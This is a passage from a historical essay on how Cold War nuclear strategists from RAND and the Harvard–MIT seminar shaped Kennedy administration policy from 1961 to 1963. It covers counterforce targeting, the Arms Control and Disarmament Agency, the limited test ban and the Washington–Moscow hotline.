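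During the transition, Kennedy gave Nitze an office in the Treasury to monitor the falling dollar. He also had him evaluate a plan to drive medium-range missiles around the highways of West Germany, Belgium and Holland. Nitze and the outgoing secretaries of state and defense thought it was a bad idea. Kennedy then offered Nitze a choice of three jobs. Nitze turned down the economic post at the State Department because he had held its equivalent before, and national security adviser because he thought the job unimportant. Bundy became national security adviser and made the job one of the most powerful in the government.

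Nitze chose the post of deputy secretary of defense, but McNamara insisted on picking his own deputy and preferred Roswell Gilpatric. According to Time's *Brains Behind the Muscle*, Gilpatric, a former under secretary of the Air Force, had been a main contributor to Senator Symington's transition report on bringing the services closer together. Robert Lovett, the former secretary of defense, telephoned Nitze to offer him ISA instead.

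Lovett and Clark Clifford, a lawyer who had worked for Truman, led the search for the cabinet. These men had known each other for years. Nitze recommended Dean Rusk for secretary of state. Rusk had run the Rockefeller Foundation, where Lovett chaired the board, and had authorized a grant to Nitze's research center. John McCloy, who advised Kennedy on arms control before ACDA existed, was an elder statesman with standing in both parties, as James Goodby notes. Most of the strategists who entered the government worked one or two levels below men whom Lovett's generation had chosen or approved.

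### McNamara's search for analysts

McNamara became secretary of defense on 21 January 1961, after running the Ford Motor Company. He had studied bombing statistics for the Army Air Forces during World War II, and he saw the Pentagon's job as defending the country with the least risk, the lowest cost and the fewest combat deaths. According to War on the Rocks, this made national security an optimization problem, the kind RAND's analysts had worked on for almost fifteen years. Hiring RAND economists was a quick way for McNamara to get people who already knew both the method and the weapons.

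McNamara also needed a way to disagree with the military. According to a 1962 article in Time, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had been used to giving advice "as though it were engraved on stone." A secretary who received one recommendation could accept or reject it, but he could not easily tell what else the money would buy. McNamara's analysts gave him several options with the costs and effects of each, including some that no service had proposed, and he chose among them.

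The press called these analysts the "Whiz Kids," a name it had earlier given McNamara and nine fellow officers who went to work for Ford together. Of the five that Time considered most influential in 1962, only Enthoven and Rowen came from RAND. Harold Brown, the director of research and engineering, was a physicist from the University of California's Radiation Laboratory, where he had worked on the design and detection of nuclear explosions. Merton Peck, who worked under Enthoven on ground forces, had taught at Harvard Business School. Adam Yarmolinsky, McNamara's special assistant, was a lawyer.

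Rowen had the closest links to both circles, having worked at RAND and discussed Schelling and Halperin's draft at the Cambridge seminar. At 36 he was Nitze's deputy for policy planning and concentrated on long-range questions, while others in ISA handled daily business. He could recognize a RAND or Cambridge argument in a memo and was senior enough to bring it to Nitze.

### Consultancies and clearances

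A consultant could see secret papers and draft new ones without leaving his university or research institute. He could not make decisions, and an official who disliked his advice could choose not to invite him back.

Kaufmann had more influence than most consultants because he wrote well. In *Realistically imagining the unimaginable*, an undergraduate thesis based partly on Kaufmann's papers, Li (2018) follows him from RAND to the Pentagon in 1961. Kaufmann went on to draft speeches, reports and memos under seven secretaries of defense, and called himself a "ghost-writer." Li argues that he had enough independence to shape the policy he was describing. This is plausible, because officials often settle a policy's details only when someone has to write them down. But a secretary could cross out anything he disagreed with, so a sentence in Kaufmann's draft is weak evidence that the idea was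 Kaufmann's.

Schelling's consulting also gave him problems to study. In the Epicenter tribute, Atkinson writes that Schelling's talks with the officers in charge of the strategic forces showed him problems nobody had thought through, such as whether bomber crews would be fit to fly after responding to a false alarm. Robert Bowie had founded Harvard's center partly because he remembered from his own time in government that officials urgently needed long-range research but seldom had time to do it. A professor who visited Washington regularly could supply that research, although he would usually not be in the meeting where someone used it.

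Only people with security clearances could take part. Someone without one could not read the papers he was supposed to criticize. RAND's staff already had clearances for their Air Force work, and Wiesner and other members of government panels needed them too. In 1967 Katzenbach told Johnson that Schelling's clearance was current. Enthoven later arranged for his analysts to see the basic intelligence data, and had them analyze it themselves instead of relying on summaries.

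Officials also called in experts for particular problems. Nitze complained to McNamara that scientists were giving him conflicting advice about how to place instruments to detect nuclear tests. McNamara told him to write fifty important issues on fifty cards, gather every expert on each, and make fifty decisions. Nitze did so, and policy followed from his decisions, though he admitted that some turned out to be wrong. Experts could get a hearing this way without holding a post, but Nitze chose the questions.

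### Drafts and former colleagues

Schelling and Halperin had a further advantage, because future officials had already heard their ideas. They wrote chapters of their book in the fall of 1960 and discussed them in the Harvard–MIT seminar, whose members included Bundy, Rostow, Rowen, Kaysen and Chayes. Under Kennedy, Bundy and Kaysen worked in the White House, as Rostow did at first, while Rowen went to the Pentagon and Chayes to the State Department. Epicenter is slightly wrong in saying that all five took important positions in the White House. Having readers in all three places was probably better for Schelling and Halperin, since all three would have to agree on any arms control proposal.

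Schelling told Atkinson in 2005, 44 years later, that the book had reached officials within two weeks of the inauguration. The 5 February date on Schelling and Halperin's text supports his memory fairly well, but it does not show who received or read a copy. Those who had attended the seminar hardly needed to read it, because they had heard the arguments and could object to them while Schelling and Halperin could still make changes.

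These friendships remained useful. The Harvard Crimson later credited the Harvard center with prodding Rostow and Rowen to press for the hot line. Schelling said that neither man was "known as being a dove," but that both strongly favored arms arrangements with the Soviet Union. Not being seen as doves probably helped them, since a Pentagon colleague could not easily dismiss a proposal from Rowen as the work of a disarmament enthusiast.

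### A count from the *Daedalus* issue

These examples are all people who succeeded, so it helps to start from a list made before the election. The arms control issue of Daedalus names its authors, its guest editorial board, and the consultants and conference participants whose comments Holton found useful. Without duplicates, the list has 57 people: 21 authors, including the compiler of the bibliography, three board members who were not authors, and 33 consultants or participants.

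The count includes anyone on the list who held a full-time civilian post in the executive branch at any time between Kennedy's inauguration and the end of 1963. It excludes consultants, advisory committee members, and staff at RAND and the weapons laboratories. It also excludes Humphrey, who was a senator throughout.

At least seven of the 57, or 12 percent, qualify:

- **New appointees:** Wiesner, Nitze, Rowen and Harold Brown.
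- **People already in the government in 1960:** Spurgeon Keeny of the president's science staff, Herbert Scoville of the CIA, and Ronald Spiers of the State Department.

Seven is a minimum, because the later careers of some less prominent guests are hard to trace. Wiesner was the only one of the 21 authors to take a full-time executive post, so writing about arms control in 1960 evidently did not often lead to a government job.

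The list also leaves out eight of the eleven people in the earlier table, including only Nitze, Rowen and Wiesner. Of the missing eight, Bundy, Kaysen, Rostow and Chayes were in the Harvard–MIT seminar, and three others came from RAND. In 1960, the seminar's membership would have been a better guide to future officials than the list of people who wrote the field's main publication.

The count cannot show that taking part helped anyone get a job, because Holton and his colleagues invited people who already mattered in defense policy. Nitze, for example, would have been a candidate for high office even without the conference. A proper test would compare how many participants Kennedy appointed with how many he appointed from a similar group of scholars and officials who had nothing to do with arms control.

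Many of the authors had been advising the government before Kennedy took office. Wiesner claimed that nearly all had worked closely with it, but the biographical notes in the back of the issue list a federal role in 1960 for seven of the 21. All but Humphrey's were part-time. Brennan, for example, advised the Executive Office of the President on arms control, Kissinger was a consultant to a group that evaluated weapons for the Joint Chiefs, and Teller served on advisory boards of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force. At least three others had worked for the government or advised it earlier. Wiesner may have been counting informal advice and secret work that the notes omit. Several of these people already had a hearing under Eisenhower, so the 1960 election changed which officials heard them more than it brought in unknown outsiders.

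### Resentment in the services

The Air Force had some reason to welcome the new administration. In 1960 it received nearly $8 billion for aircraft, missiles and research, and its supporters wanted more. The New Republic noted that Kennedy's officials soon asked for extra money to meet some of their requests. The quarrel was as much about who had the authority to judge what the Air Force needed as about the size of its budget.

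Officers complained to Time in 1962 that the analysts had "never fired a shot in anger" and were telling experienced soldiers what to do. They felt the analysts treated their knowledge as obsolete, their loyalty to their service as bias, and their unfamiliarity with the new jargon as stupidity. One Air Force officer blamed the analysts' computers for the cutback of the RS-70, a large bomber that General LeMay, by then the Air Force chief of staff, badly wanted. The analysts thought the military relied too much on tradition and intuition, and used vague sentences in its papers to cover up disagreements between the services.

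Enthoven conceded that calculation could not establish whether an ally was reliable or how people would react to a military operation, and that such judgments required experience. But he said no one could work out by intuition alone how many missiles it would take to destroy a set of targets. This division of labor is reasonable, although it leaves out RAND's old problem of choosing what to measure. An officer who objected to the choice of targets could have a good point even if he could not follow the arithmetic.

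Enthoven explained his view of military professionals in an American Heritage interview, *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*. After leaving the Pentagon he studied the economics of health care, and doctors reminded him of admirals. Both were highly trained and thought their work too important for anyone to ask what it cost. He did not think generals were less intelligent than other professionals. In his account, a man who had spent his career improving bombers would naturally want a better bomber, and nobody at the bargaining table spoke for a weapon as new as the Polaris submarine. Enthoven had an obvious interest in attributing his opponents' arguments to their careers, and his own support for economic analysis could be attributed to his career as an economist.

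LeMay's dislike of Nitze was personal and went back to 1945. Nitze had worked on the official survey of wartime bombing, which criticized the air campaign against Japan that LeMay had designed. Later he apparently visited Strategic Air Command's headquarters and lectured LeMay on the theory that atomic weapons could deter wars but not win them. An unnamed general told *Newsweek* that Nitze wanted to "throw the A-bombs out and fight with bayonets," and the Cornell University Press biography suggests the general may have been LeMay. The charge was unfair, because Nitze thought American nuclear superiority was necessary but not enough.

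Some officers came to respect individual civilians. An Air Force planner told Time that the military yelled whenever Rowen raised a sensitive subject, "but he always knows what he's talking about." Yarmolinsky impressed soldiers by making an unscheduled parachute jump with an Army Special Forces group he was inspecting. The services also began to recruit young university-trained officers who could argue in McNamara's terms. An Army planner said that officers could no longer win a point by appealing to their professional knowledge and now had to prove it.

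### The Air Force and RAND

RAND's position was especially awkward, because the Air Force had paid for the studies that McNamara's staff now used against some of its programs. Enthoven said that the opposition to LeMay's bomber rested mainly on work done at RAND. In return for their freedom, RAND's analysts had kept their advice confidential. They didn't talk to the press, the Army or the Navy, and even within the Air Force few people outside headquarters saw their work. LeMay could tolerate their calling Polaris a good weapon as long as they said so only to him. Enthoven thought both the Air Force and the analysts were surprised when people like him suddenly worked for the secretary of defense.

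The quarrel with RAND itself reached a crisis in the spring of 1962. Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on defense consultants, and Eugene Zuckert, the secretary of the Air Force, tried to bring RAND under tighter control. Frank Collbohm, RAND's president, refused. According to Hounshell, he told Zuckert that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to shut it down immediately.

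Zuckert's deputy, Max Golden, met Collbohm to look for a compromise and reported on 28 April that he had failed. After listening for more than an hour, he told Collbohm that the Air Force, unlike RAND, could not allow itself "the callous luxury of jeopardizing the national interest." He then accepted the old terms, "with a gun at our head." The Air Force evidently depended on RAND too much to test whether Collbohm was bluffing.

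Resentment of RAND's former staff may have contributed, but Hounshell, who had research help from the RAND historian David Jardini, names pressure from Congress as the cause. Hounshell found Golden's memo among LeMay's papers, which suggests that LeMay was at least following the dispute. It doesn't show that he started it or wanted to punish RAND for what Enthoven and Rowen were doing in the Pentagon.

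RAND's leaders had their own reasons to want more independence from the Air Force. Frank Stanton, who chaired its board, recalled in his Columbia University interview that RAND generally discussed its ideas for studies with the Air Force. He couldn't remember the Air Force ever forbidding one, but RAND wanted to study some subjects without asking. He pleaded with the Pentagon for a little extra money on each job so that RAND could save up for those studies. When Collbohm retired a few years later, RAND chose Rowen to succeed him, as Time's *Top Hand at Rand* reported.

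## Which of their ideas became policy by 1963, and which did not?

Kennedy's officials never agreed on a written nuclear doctrine, so the best evidence of what became policy is in budgets, war plans, laws and treaties. Eisenhower's National Security Council had worked from a paper called "Basic National Security Policy." Kennedy ordered a new version in February 1961, and by 19 May Nitze's staff in ISA had drafted the military sections. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a guide to the official documents, the White House liked the draft's emphasis on meeting Soviet provocations without nuclear weapons at first, but thought it dealt poorly with the problems of counterforce. The Joint Chiefs warned that "an overly inhibited" policy could weaken "the offensive spirit." McNamara reportedly decided that a finished paper was not worth six to eight weeks of argument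 inside the Pentagon. Rostow kept drafting at the State Department, but in January 1963 Kennedy canceled Eisenhower's paper without replacing it.

### Missiles that could survive an attack

McNamara accepted Wohlstetter's main argument almost at once, at least in what he bought. The outgoing administration had authorized 19 Polaris submarines and planned for 540 Minuteman missiles, which used solid fuel and could be kept in underground silos, by mid-1964. Early in February 1961 McNamara decided to get five of the submarines ten months sooner. On 20 February he recommended another $2 billion for nuclear and conventional forces. He sped up Polaris rather than Minuteman because the submarines were so hard to attack, but he also proposed doubling Minuteman production capacity in case he wanted more missiles later.

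An official who cared only about the number of missiles would have had no reason to prefer submarines. But Eisenhower had started both programs, so McNamara was expanding a change already under way.

In the fall he sent Kennedy the first of a series of long budget memos, asking for 1,000 Minutemen and 656 Polaris missiles, enough for 41 submarines with 16 missiles each, by mid-1967. He also cut back purchases of long-range bombers, which Wohlstetter had considered a poor long-term investment. Carl Kaysen, Bundy's deputy, and the Bureau of the Budget argued unsuccessfully for fewer missiles.

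Proposals to shelter the population had less success than proposals to shelter missiles. The Gaither panel had wanted population shelters in 1957, and Herman Kahn had argued for civil defense ever since. The administration approved a substantial program, but Congress would not fund it.

### Accidents and unauthorized use

Protected missiles were also meant to make accidental war less likely by giving a president time to check an alarm. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, asked for forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory when the lights start flashing." McNamara's submarines fit that description much better than bombers on 15-minute alert.

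Survivable forces do not stop an officer or an ally from firing a weapon without orders. Fred Iklé and his colleagues at RAND had studied this danger in 1958 and recommended coded locks on the weapons. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, took up the idea, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. The order did not cover the bombers and missiles based in the United States, where the Strategic Air Command relied on procedures and on officers checking one another.

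### Kaufmann's briefing and the war plan

The Joint Chiefs approved the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) in December 1960. It combined the Air Force's and the Navy's nuclear targets and aimed at what its planners called an "optimum mix" of military and urban targets. A president who used it would have had little choice about what to attack or when to stop.

In February 1961 William Kaufmann briefed McNamara on a strategy he had developed at RAND. If war came, he argued, the United States should attack Soviet nuclear forces first, avoid Soviet cities, and hold back enough protected weapons to destroy those cities later. Soviet leaders would then still have something to lose, and therefore a reason to spare American cities. The reserve was useful only if it could survive, so the strategy needed the protected forces Wohlstetter had advocated. It also overlapped with Schelling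 and Halperin's third aim for arms control, limiting the violence of a war that had already started.

McNamara used much the same reasoning in his fall memo to Kennedy. After a Soviet attack, the first American salvo would go against Soviet forces, and some weapons would stay in reserve for use against military, industrial and population targets. He rejected two alternatives:

- **Minimum deterrence** was a fairly small force aimed only at cities. McNamara thought it would do nothing to limit the damage once deterrence failed, and would not protect American allies.
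- **A full first-strike capability** was a force able to destroy the enemy in one blow. He thought the United States could not achieve it, and that trying to would speed up the arms race.

A new SIOP along these lines took effect in June 1962, sixteen months after Kaufmann's briefing. The following year's plan was very similar. This idea probably affected what American forces would have done in a war more directly than any of the strategists' other ideas.

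McNamara explained the strategy to NATO ministers at a secret session in Athens that spring. In June he gave a public version in a commencement speech at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. He said the United States would aim to destroy an enemy's military forces, not its civilians, which would give the enemy a strong reason to spare American civilians too. Kaufmann helped write both speeches.

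By then McNamara already had doubts. Before he spoke at Ann Arbor, he had scribbled on a memo that comparing the two sides' military positions after a nuclear war meant little to him "when each side has the capacity to destroy the other's civilization." In his budget memo of November 1962, he put counterforce second to a protected force that could survive any attack and destroy Soviet urban society, if necessary in a controlled way. A year later he called this "assured destruction" and defined it as the ability, after a well-executed Soviet surprise attack, to destroy the Soviet government, its military controls, and a large percentage of the population and economy.

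Assured destruction calls for a second-strike capability of a minimum size, which made it useful to Defense Secretary McNamara when he had to defend a budget. If 300 surviving missiles could do the required damage, he could refuse to buy more than were needed for 300 to survive. Counterforce sets no such limit, since every new Soviet missile is another target. The Air Force could use McNamara's own counterforce strategy to ask for a larger force than he wanted, which was probably one of his reasons for moving away from it.

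McNamara changed his argument for the forces more than he changed the war plan. His public statements might have suggested that he had adopted and dropped counterforce within a year or so. But he told Kennedy in 1963 that the calculation of assured destruction was "not a reflection of our actual targeting doctrine," and he was still willing to spend some money on limiting damage to the United States.

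### Schelling's paper on Berlin

In July 1961 Schelling wrote about how to use a few nuclear weapons without starting the kind of general war Kaufmann had written about. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights in Berlin. American and allied troops could not hold West Berlin against a determined Soviet attack, and if they lost, Kennedy would have had to accept defeat or use nuclear weapons.

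Schelling argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should use them to convince Soviet leaders that general war was becoming more likely, not to win the local battle. Officers trying to win the battle would want to use as many weapons as it took to destroy troops and bridges, while those sending a warning would want very few weapons, tight control from Washington, and a pause for Moscow to respond.

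Schelling's paper reached Kennedy as the eleventh of twelve items in a *Memorandum for the President* (1961), dated 21 July and almost certainly written by Bundy, the national security adviser. Bundy called the paper "very intelligent." He wrote that if Kennedy found it at all persuasive, he would want to start work on these problems at the Pentagon, where there was "still a hideous jump between conventional warfare and a single massive all-out blast." The memo shows that Bundy thought Schelling had found a real gap in American planning, but it does not record Kennedy's opinion.

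Officials followed it up. In October the CIA's *Probable Soviet and Other Reactions to Certain US Military Measures* (1961) examined how the Soviet Union, NATO and other countries would react to selective American use of nuclear weapons over Berlin. Kennedy's directive on military action in a Berlin conflict, dated 23 October, listed the steps to take if conventional forces failed. The first nuclear step was a selective attack meant mainly to demonstrate the will to use nuclear weapons, followed by limited use on the battlefield and then general war. The first step is close to what Schelling had proposed, but the second kept the battlefield use he had argued against.

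Nitze, whose office did much of the Berlin planning, disliked limited nuclear options. McNamara had asked him for plans that would keep a fight over Berlin below the nuclear threshold. According to Cornell University Press, Nitze expected the Soviet Union to back down when faced with superior American conventional and nuclear forces. He threatened the Soviet ambassador himself over lunch at the Metropolitan Club on 15 July, telling him that it was easy to calculate what 1,000, 7,000 or even 20,000 megatons would do to Russia.

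Key White House officials and Kennedy himself also briefly considered proposals for a limited first strike on Soviet military targets if the crisis turned violent, according to the National Security Archive's summary of research by the journalist Fred Kaplan. The proposals were attractive because the Soviet Union still had very few missiles. By Schelling's reasoning, this made the crisis dangerous, because Soviet leaders could also see how vulnerable they were and decide to strike first.

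The crisis ended without fighting, so nobody found out whether Moscow would have understood a nuclear warning shot. McNamara never became comfortable with smaller nuclear weapons. General Maxwell Taylor wanted weapons with yields below a kiloton, to provide a separate stage between conventional and general war. McNamara ordered studies, but they did not persuade him. In late 1963 he still thought the kind of tactical nuclear war the military was planning was likely to escalate. He also admitted that the government had not fully worked out what such weapons were for.

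### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

In its last year, the Eisenhower administration set up a small Disarmament Administration inside the State Department, which the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) replaced. Goodby, who worked on the test ban at ACDA,
calls the creation of the earlier office essentially a political response to Kennedy's complaint that Eisenhower had not taken arms control seriously (*The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*).

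Senator Hubert Humphrey argued for a stronger organization in his 1960 Daedalus essay and sponsored the bill in the Senate the next year. John McCloy worked out the administration's position, including what kind of agency to ask for. He also prepared a new American disarmament plan. According to the State Department's *List of Documents*, he sent it to Kennedy on 11 August with advice on the points that officials had not yet cleared. Kennedy presented the plan to the United Nations on 25 September, and ACDA came into existence the next day.

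Goodby considers two parts of ACDA's charter essential. The director advised the president, so he could present a view that the State Department or the Pentagon opposed. The agency could also hire an unusual mix of people. The State Department's experienced test ban negotiators moved to ACDA, where they joined lawyers and the first-class group of scientists that the State Department had lacked. But Congress placed the director under the secretary of state and barred the government from using the new law to reduce American forces without a treaty or further legislation.

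ACDA's charter put it in a good position to draft and propose treaties with Moscow, but much of arms control as Schelling and Halperin defined it consisted of a country's choices about its own weapons. McNamara, rather than ACDA, made those choices, including how many Minutemen to build and where to aim them.

Kennedy's plan for the United Nations was called a "Program for General and Complete Disarmament in a Peaceful World," although few of the strategists thought this goal was within reach. Its more modest proposals were closer to their work. According to the history published with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), these proposals included advance notice of military movements, observation posts at air bases and major transportation centers, and a commission to study further risks such as "failure of communication." In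 April 1962 the United States also proposed an exchange of military missions.

Schelling's idea that the United States and the Soviet Union station observers in each other's countries became an official proposal within about two years. The Soviet Union accepted some of it in July 1962, when it proposed military missions, notice of large troop movements and better communications. But it would agree to these measures only as part of its plan for complete disarmament. By the end of 1963 neither side had stationed any of the observers.

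### The limited test ban

ACDA's most important work before 1963 was on a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, which hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to sign. By April 1961 Kennedy had decided to continue Eisenhower's effort to reach such a ban. Underground tests were still the obstacle because the instruments of the time could not reliably tell them from earthquakes.

In the summer of 1962 ACDA drafted two treaties. The comprehensive treaty banned all tests and had long provisions for inspection. The limited treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each government could detect them with its own instruments. Alan Neidle, an ACDA lawyer, wrote most of the limited treaty. Senior officials from several agencies spent most of their time on the comprehensive draft's inspection rules and passed the limited draft with little discussion. The United States and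 Britain presented both treaties on 27 August, and the Soviet Union immediately rejected them.

The two drafts were part of a negotiating plan in which the Western governments said they preferred a complete ban but would accept a limited one if the Soviet Union refused inspection. The British argued that the limited ban had a chance only if the public and the Soviet government believed a complete ban was a real possibility. ACDA therefore had to promote the complete ban to win acceptance for the limited one.

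The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 revived Khrushchev's interest in a test ban. On 19 December he offered to accept two or three inspections a year, believing that an American negotiator had said three would be enough. The United States had recently been asking for 20, and Kennedy thought the Senate would never accept as few as three. To see why the number mattered, suppose that instruments pick up 100 unexplained underground signals in the Soviet Union in a year, that ten of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random. Their chance of visiting at least one test site is about 90 percent with 20 inspections and about 27 percent with three. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious signals, but a government hiding tests would try to make their signals look ordinary.

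Talks in New York in January 1963 broke up over this. Khrushchev was angry because he thought he had taken a political risk to make a good offer. In March the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed approaching him again, perhaps through special envoys. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, called the initiative suspicious, and Kennedy's first reply was discouraging. Macmillan tried again. On 10 April ACDA's director, William Foster, sent Bundy a draft letter to Khrushchev that Goodby had written. Kennedy and Macmillan combined parts of it with a British draft, settled the wording partly by telephone, and sent the letter on 15 April. Khrushchev complained at length but accepted the envoys.

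Kennedy announced on 10 June that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere. Foster had recommended this twice in 1962, and Kaysen had worked on it in the White House. Schelling had written about this kind of restraint without a treaty. On 2 July Khrushchev said he could accept a limited ban. Averell Harriman led the American delegation to Moscow, where the negotiators needed only ten days because they worked from the 1962 text.

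The Joint Chiefs had individually decided that month that the treaty was not in the national interest. McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, opposed reopening the question, and Kennedy sided with them. Goodby thinks that without ACDA the decisions would probably have waited for a second term. He helped write the papers, so he had reason to think well of them, but he gives as much weight to Macmillan's persistence.

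The limited test ban only partly matched the strategists' ideas. It had the simple, conspicuous limit that Schelling recommended, since a government either tests in the air or doesn't. But because both sides could go on testing underground, it left open the question he had asked in 1960 of whether further tests would do more to protect retaliatory weapons or to threaten them. Kennedy's main argument for a test ban was that it would slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, not that it would improve crisis stability. He sometimes also argued that it would reduce fallout.

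### The hot line

The strategists' most straightforward success in arms control was a teletype link between Washington and Moscow. Accounts of who proposed it conflict.

PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament, dates the idea of a communications link and the first drafts to 1954, the earliest date given. This is probably a misreading. The history published with the 1963 agreement says the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, but it does not mention a communications link among them.

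Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, credit Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, with first proposing the hotline to American officials in 1958. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines* also describes an unsuccessful proposal that year. Thacher (1990), in *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, describes separate efforts by the two men. Gorkin published an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev on 20 March 1960, asking them to set up a telephone line with interpreters on call day and night. He then pressed the idea on Kennedy, Nixon and Khrushchev in person. In Thacher's account, Schelling took up the idea in 1961, while working for the Defense Department, and persuaded Henry Owen, a State Department planner, who then persuaded Gerard Smith, the head of policy planning.

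Thacher's dates do not quite fit the record, because George McGhee held Smith's job for most of 1961. Smith had held it under Eisenhower, so either the conversations took place earlier or Smith supported the idea after leaving. The 1958 date is doubtful because Schelling, who chaired a government committee on war by accident, miscalculation or surprise early in 1961, was amazed to learn then that the White House had no direct, secure line to the Kremlin. He would hardly have been surprised if he had proposed one three years before. He also credited the novel *Red Alert*, in which the president telephones the Soviet leader during an accidental attack. He had bought forty copies and sent them to colleagues.

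The simplest reconstruction is that Gorkin made the idea public in 1960 and Schelling brought it to officials by early 1961, perhaps independently. This fits the Harvard Crimson's later account, which credited the Harvard center with prodding Rostow and Rowen. By 17 April 1961 the idea was familiar enough for intelligence analysts to draft a memo, *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961), for the CIA's director.

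The memo is more useful than the arguments about credit because it examines whether the link would work. The president could tell Khrushchev that he had seen alarming signals and was putting his bombers in the air as a precaution. This would be more useful than asking whether an attack was coming, since an attacker would say no. If Khrushchev was attacking, he might call it off. If not, he would probably see the American alert as defensive and alert his own forces without firing. This would interrupt the spiral of precautions that Kahn had feared. Either leader could also warn the other about a missile or bomber that had escaped control. The other side would probably believe him, because no sensible attacker would start with a single weapon and announce it.

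The CIA analysts also saw problems with the line. A leader might not be able to explain at once what his own forces were doing, and in a missile attack there would be no time to find out. Governments often want to keep their intentions unclear during a crisis, so one leader might ask for an explanation the other did not want to give. Khrushchev might use the line to complain whenever an American reconnaissance plane came near. They expected China, West Germany and France to resent it.

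Rusk recommended that Kennedy raise the idea at the Vienna summit in June 1961, but neither side raised it. Some State Department officials did not want the president talking to Khrushchev without their knowledge, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs warned of Russian tricks. The United States included the link in its treaty proposal of April 1962, and the Soviet Union added a similar provision to its own plan in July, but both plans were for complete disarmament.

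Time reported that some messages between the Kremlin and the White House took as long as seven hours during the Cuban missile crisis. On 12 December 1962 the United States proposed the link again as one of several measures that the two sides could adopt separately. The Soviet Union agreed in April 1963. Negotiators held 19 sessions between 6 May and 20 June, when they signed the agreement. The White House (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament."

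Under the agreement, messages went by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. Each government wrote in its own language and gave the other the machines to receive its messages. They chose teletype because a telephone conversation could be mistranslated or turn angry, and Kennedy thought a few heated words might lead to war. The agreement did not require either side to accept inspections or give up weapons, and each would know immediately if the other stopped answering.

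The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened on 31 August 1963 and ran at 66 words a minute. The two leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. The average Soviet message then had 99 words and the average American one 167, which would take about two and a half minutes to send. Translation and thinking would take much longer, so the line could help in a slow crisis but do little about a missile already in flight. Simon and Simon judge it a poor way to negotiate, because leaders exchanged messages faster than their diplomats could gather information.

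### A large force aimed at Soviet missiles

The arms control strategists wanted each side to have a force that could survive an attack but could not disarm the other side. McNamara's plan for 1967 called for a force that could survive an attack, but it was nearly large enough to disarm the Soviet Union. In the earlier example, where each missile had an even chance of hitting its target, 1,000 missiles left an enemy with fewer than ten of its 200. The Soviet Union had far fewer than 200 in 1961.

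The American lead was already large. The American Prospect (1994) put the American force that fall at more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* gives totals of about 27,000 American and 3,000 Soviet nuclear weapons for October 1962. Many of these could not have reached the other country, so the totals exaggerate what either side could have done in a first strike, but they were unlikely to reassure Soviet planners.

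Counterforce targeting made the size of the force more threatening. McNamara described it as a way to retaliate, but it works much better as a way to attack first. Suppose the Soviet Union has 100 missiles and fires 80. An American counterforce strike afterward can destroy at most the remaining 20, and some of its weapons will hit empty launchers. If the United States strikes first, it can target all 100. In a bad enough crisis, this could tempt an American president to strike first, or a Soviet leader to fire before he lost his missiles.

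McNamara had answers to this. He told Kennedy that no force he could buy would destroy enough Soviet weapons to make a first strike sensible, and that he did not want one that looked as if it could. American allies also depended on the threat to Soviet forces, because the United States might not go to war for West Germany if it could only destroy Soviet cities and would lose its own in return. Schelling had argued that larger forces could be more stable than smaller ones, but his argument assumed that both sides had the larger number. In 1961 only the United States was building on that scale, and a Soviet planner who followed Wohlstetter's advice to look at capabilities would have given little weight to McNamara's intentions.

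Some officials close to Kennedy came to agree with the critics. In February 1963 Bundy said there was no logic whatever to nuclear policy. He thought military planners who believed the United States would win if it killed 100 million Russians and lost 30 million Americans were living in a "total dreamland." At a meeting that September, Kennedy worried aloud about building too many weapons, and the senior officials present agreed that a preemptive strike would be futile, but they did not cancel the 1,000 Minutemen. Some in the administration feared that people in the Air Force still favored striking first.

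### How long each idea took

Each delay runs from an early publication of an idea to the first firm decision on it. The delay for the coded locks starts with the RAND study. Several ideas circulated in secret before anyone published them, so the true delays may be longer.

| Idea | First publication | Decision and official | Years | Result by 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected retaliatory forces | Wohlstetter, 1958 | Polaris speedup, February 1961 (McNamara) | 2 | Adopted |
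| An independent arms control agency | Humphrey, 1960 | Act of September 1961 (McCloy) | 1 | Adopted |
| A direct link to Moscow | Gorkin, 1960 | Agreement of June 1963 (Rusk) | 3 | Adopted |
| Attacking forces and sparing cities | Schelling and Halperin, 1961 | New war plan, June 1962 (McNamara) | 1 | Partly adopted; McNamara later gave it second place |
| Limited nuclear use as a warning | Schelling, 1960 | Berlin directive, October 1961 (Bundy) | 1 | Partly adopted; in contingency plans only |
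| Coded locks on nuclear weapons | RAND, 1958 | Order of June 1962 (Wiesner) | 4 | Partly adopted; NATO weapons only |
| A ban on nuclear tests | Negotiators, 1958 | Treaty of July 1963 (Foster and Harriman) | 5 | Partly adopted; underground tests continued |
| Observers in each other's countries | Schelling, 1960 | American proposal, September 1961 (McCloy) | 1 | Proposed, but no agreement |
| Avoiding weapons that threaten the enemy's deterrent | Schelling, 1959 | Plan for 1,000 Minutemen, fall 1961 (McNamara) | 2 | Rejected |
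| Shelters for the population | Kahn, 1960 | Congress refused the money, 1962 | 2 | Rejected |

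## Did the strategists' ideas cause these policies?

A book may have had no influence on a policy adopted a year or two after its publication. There is a good case that the strategists gave officials workable options and a vocabulary for discussing them, but it is harder to show that they gave officials new goals.

### Adler's case for the strategists

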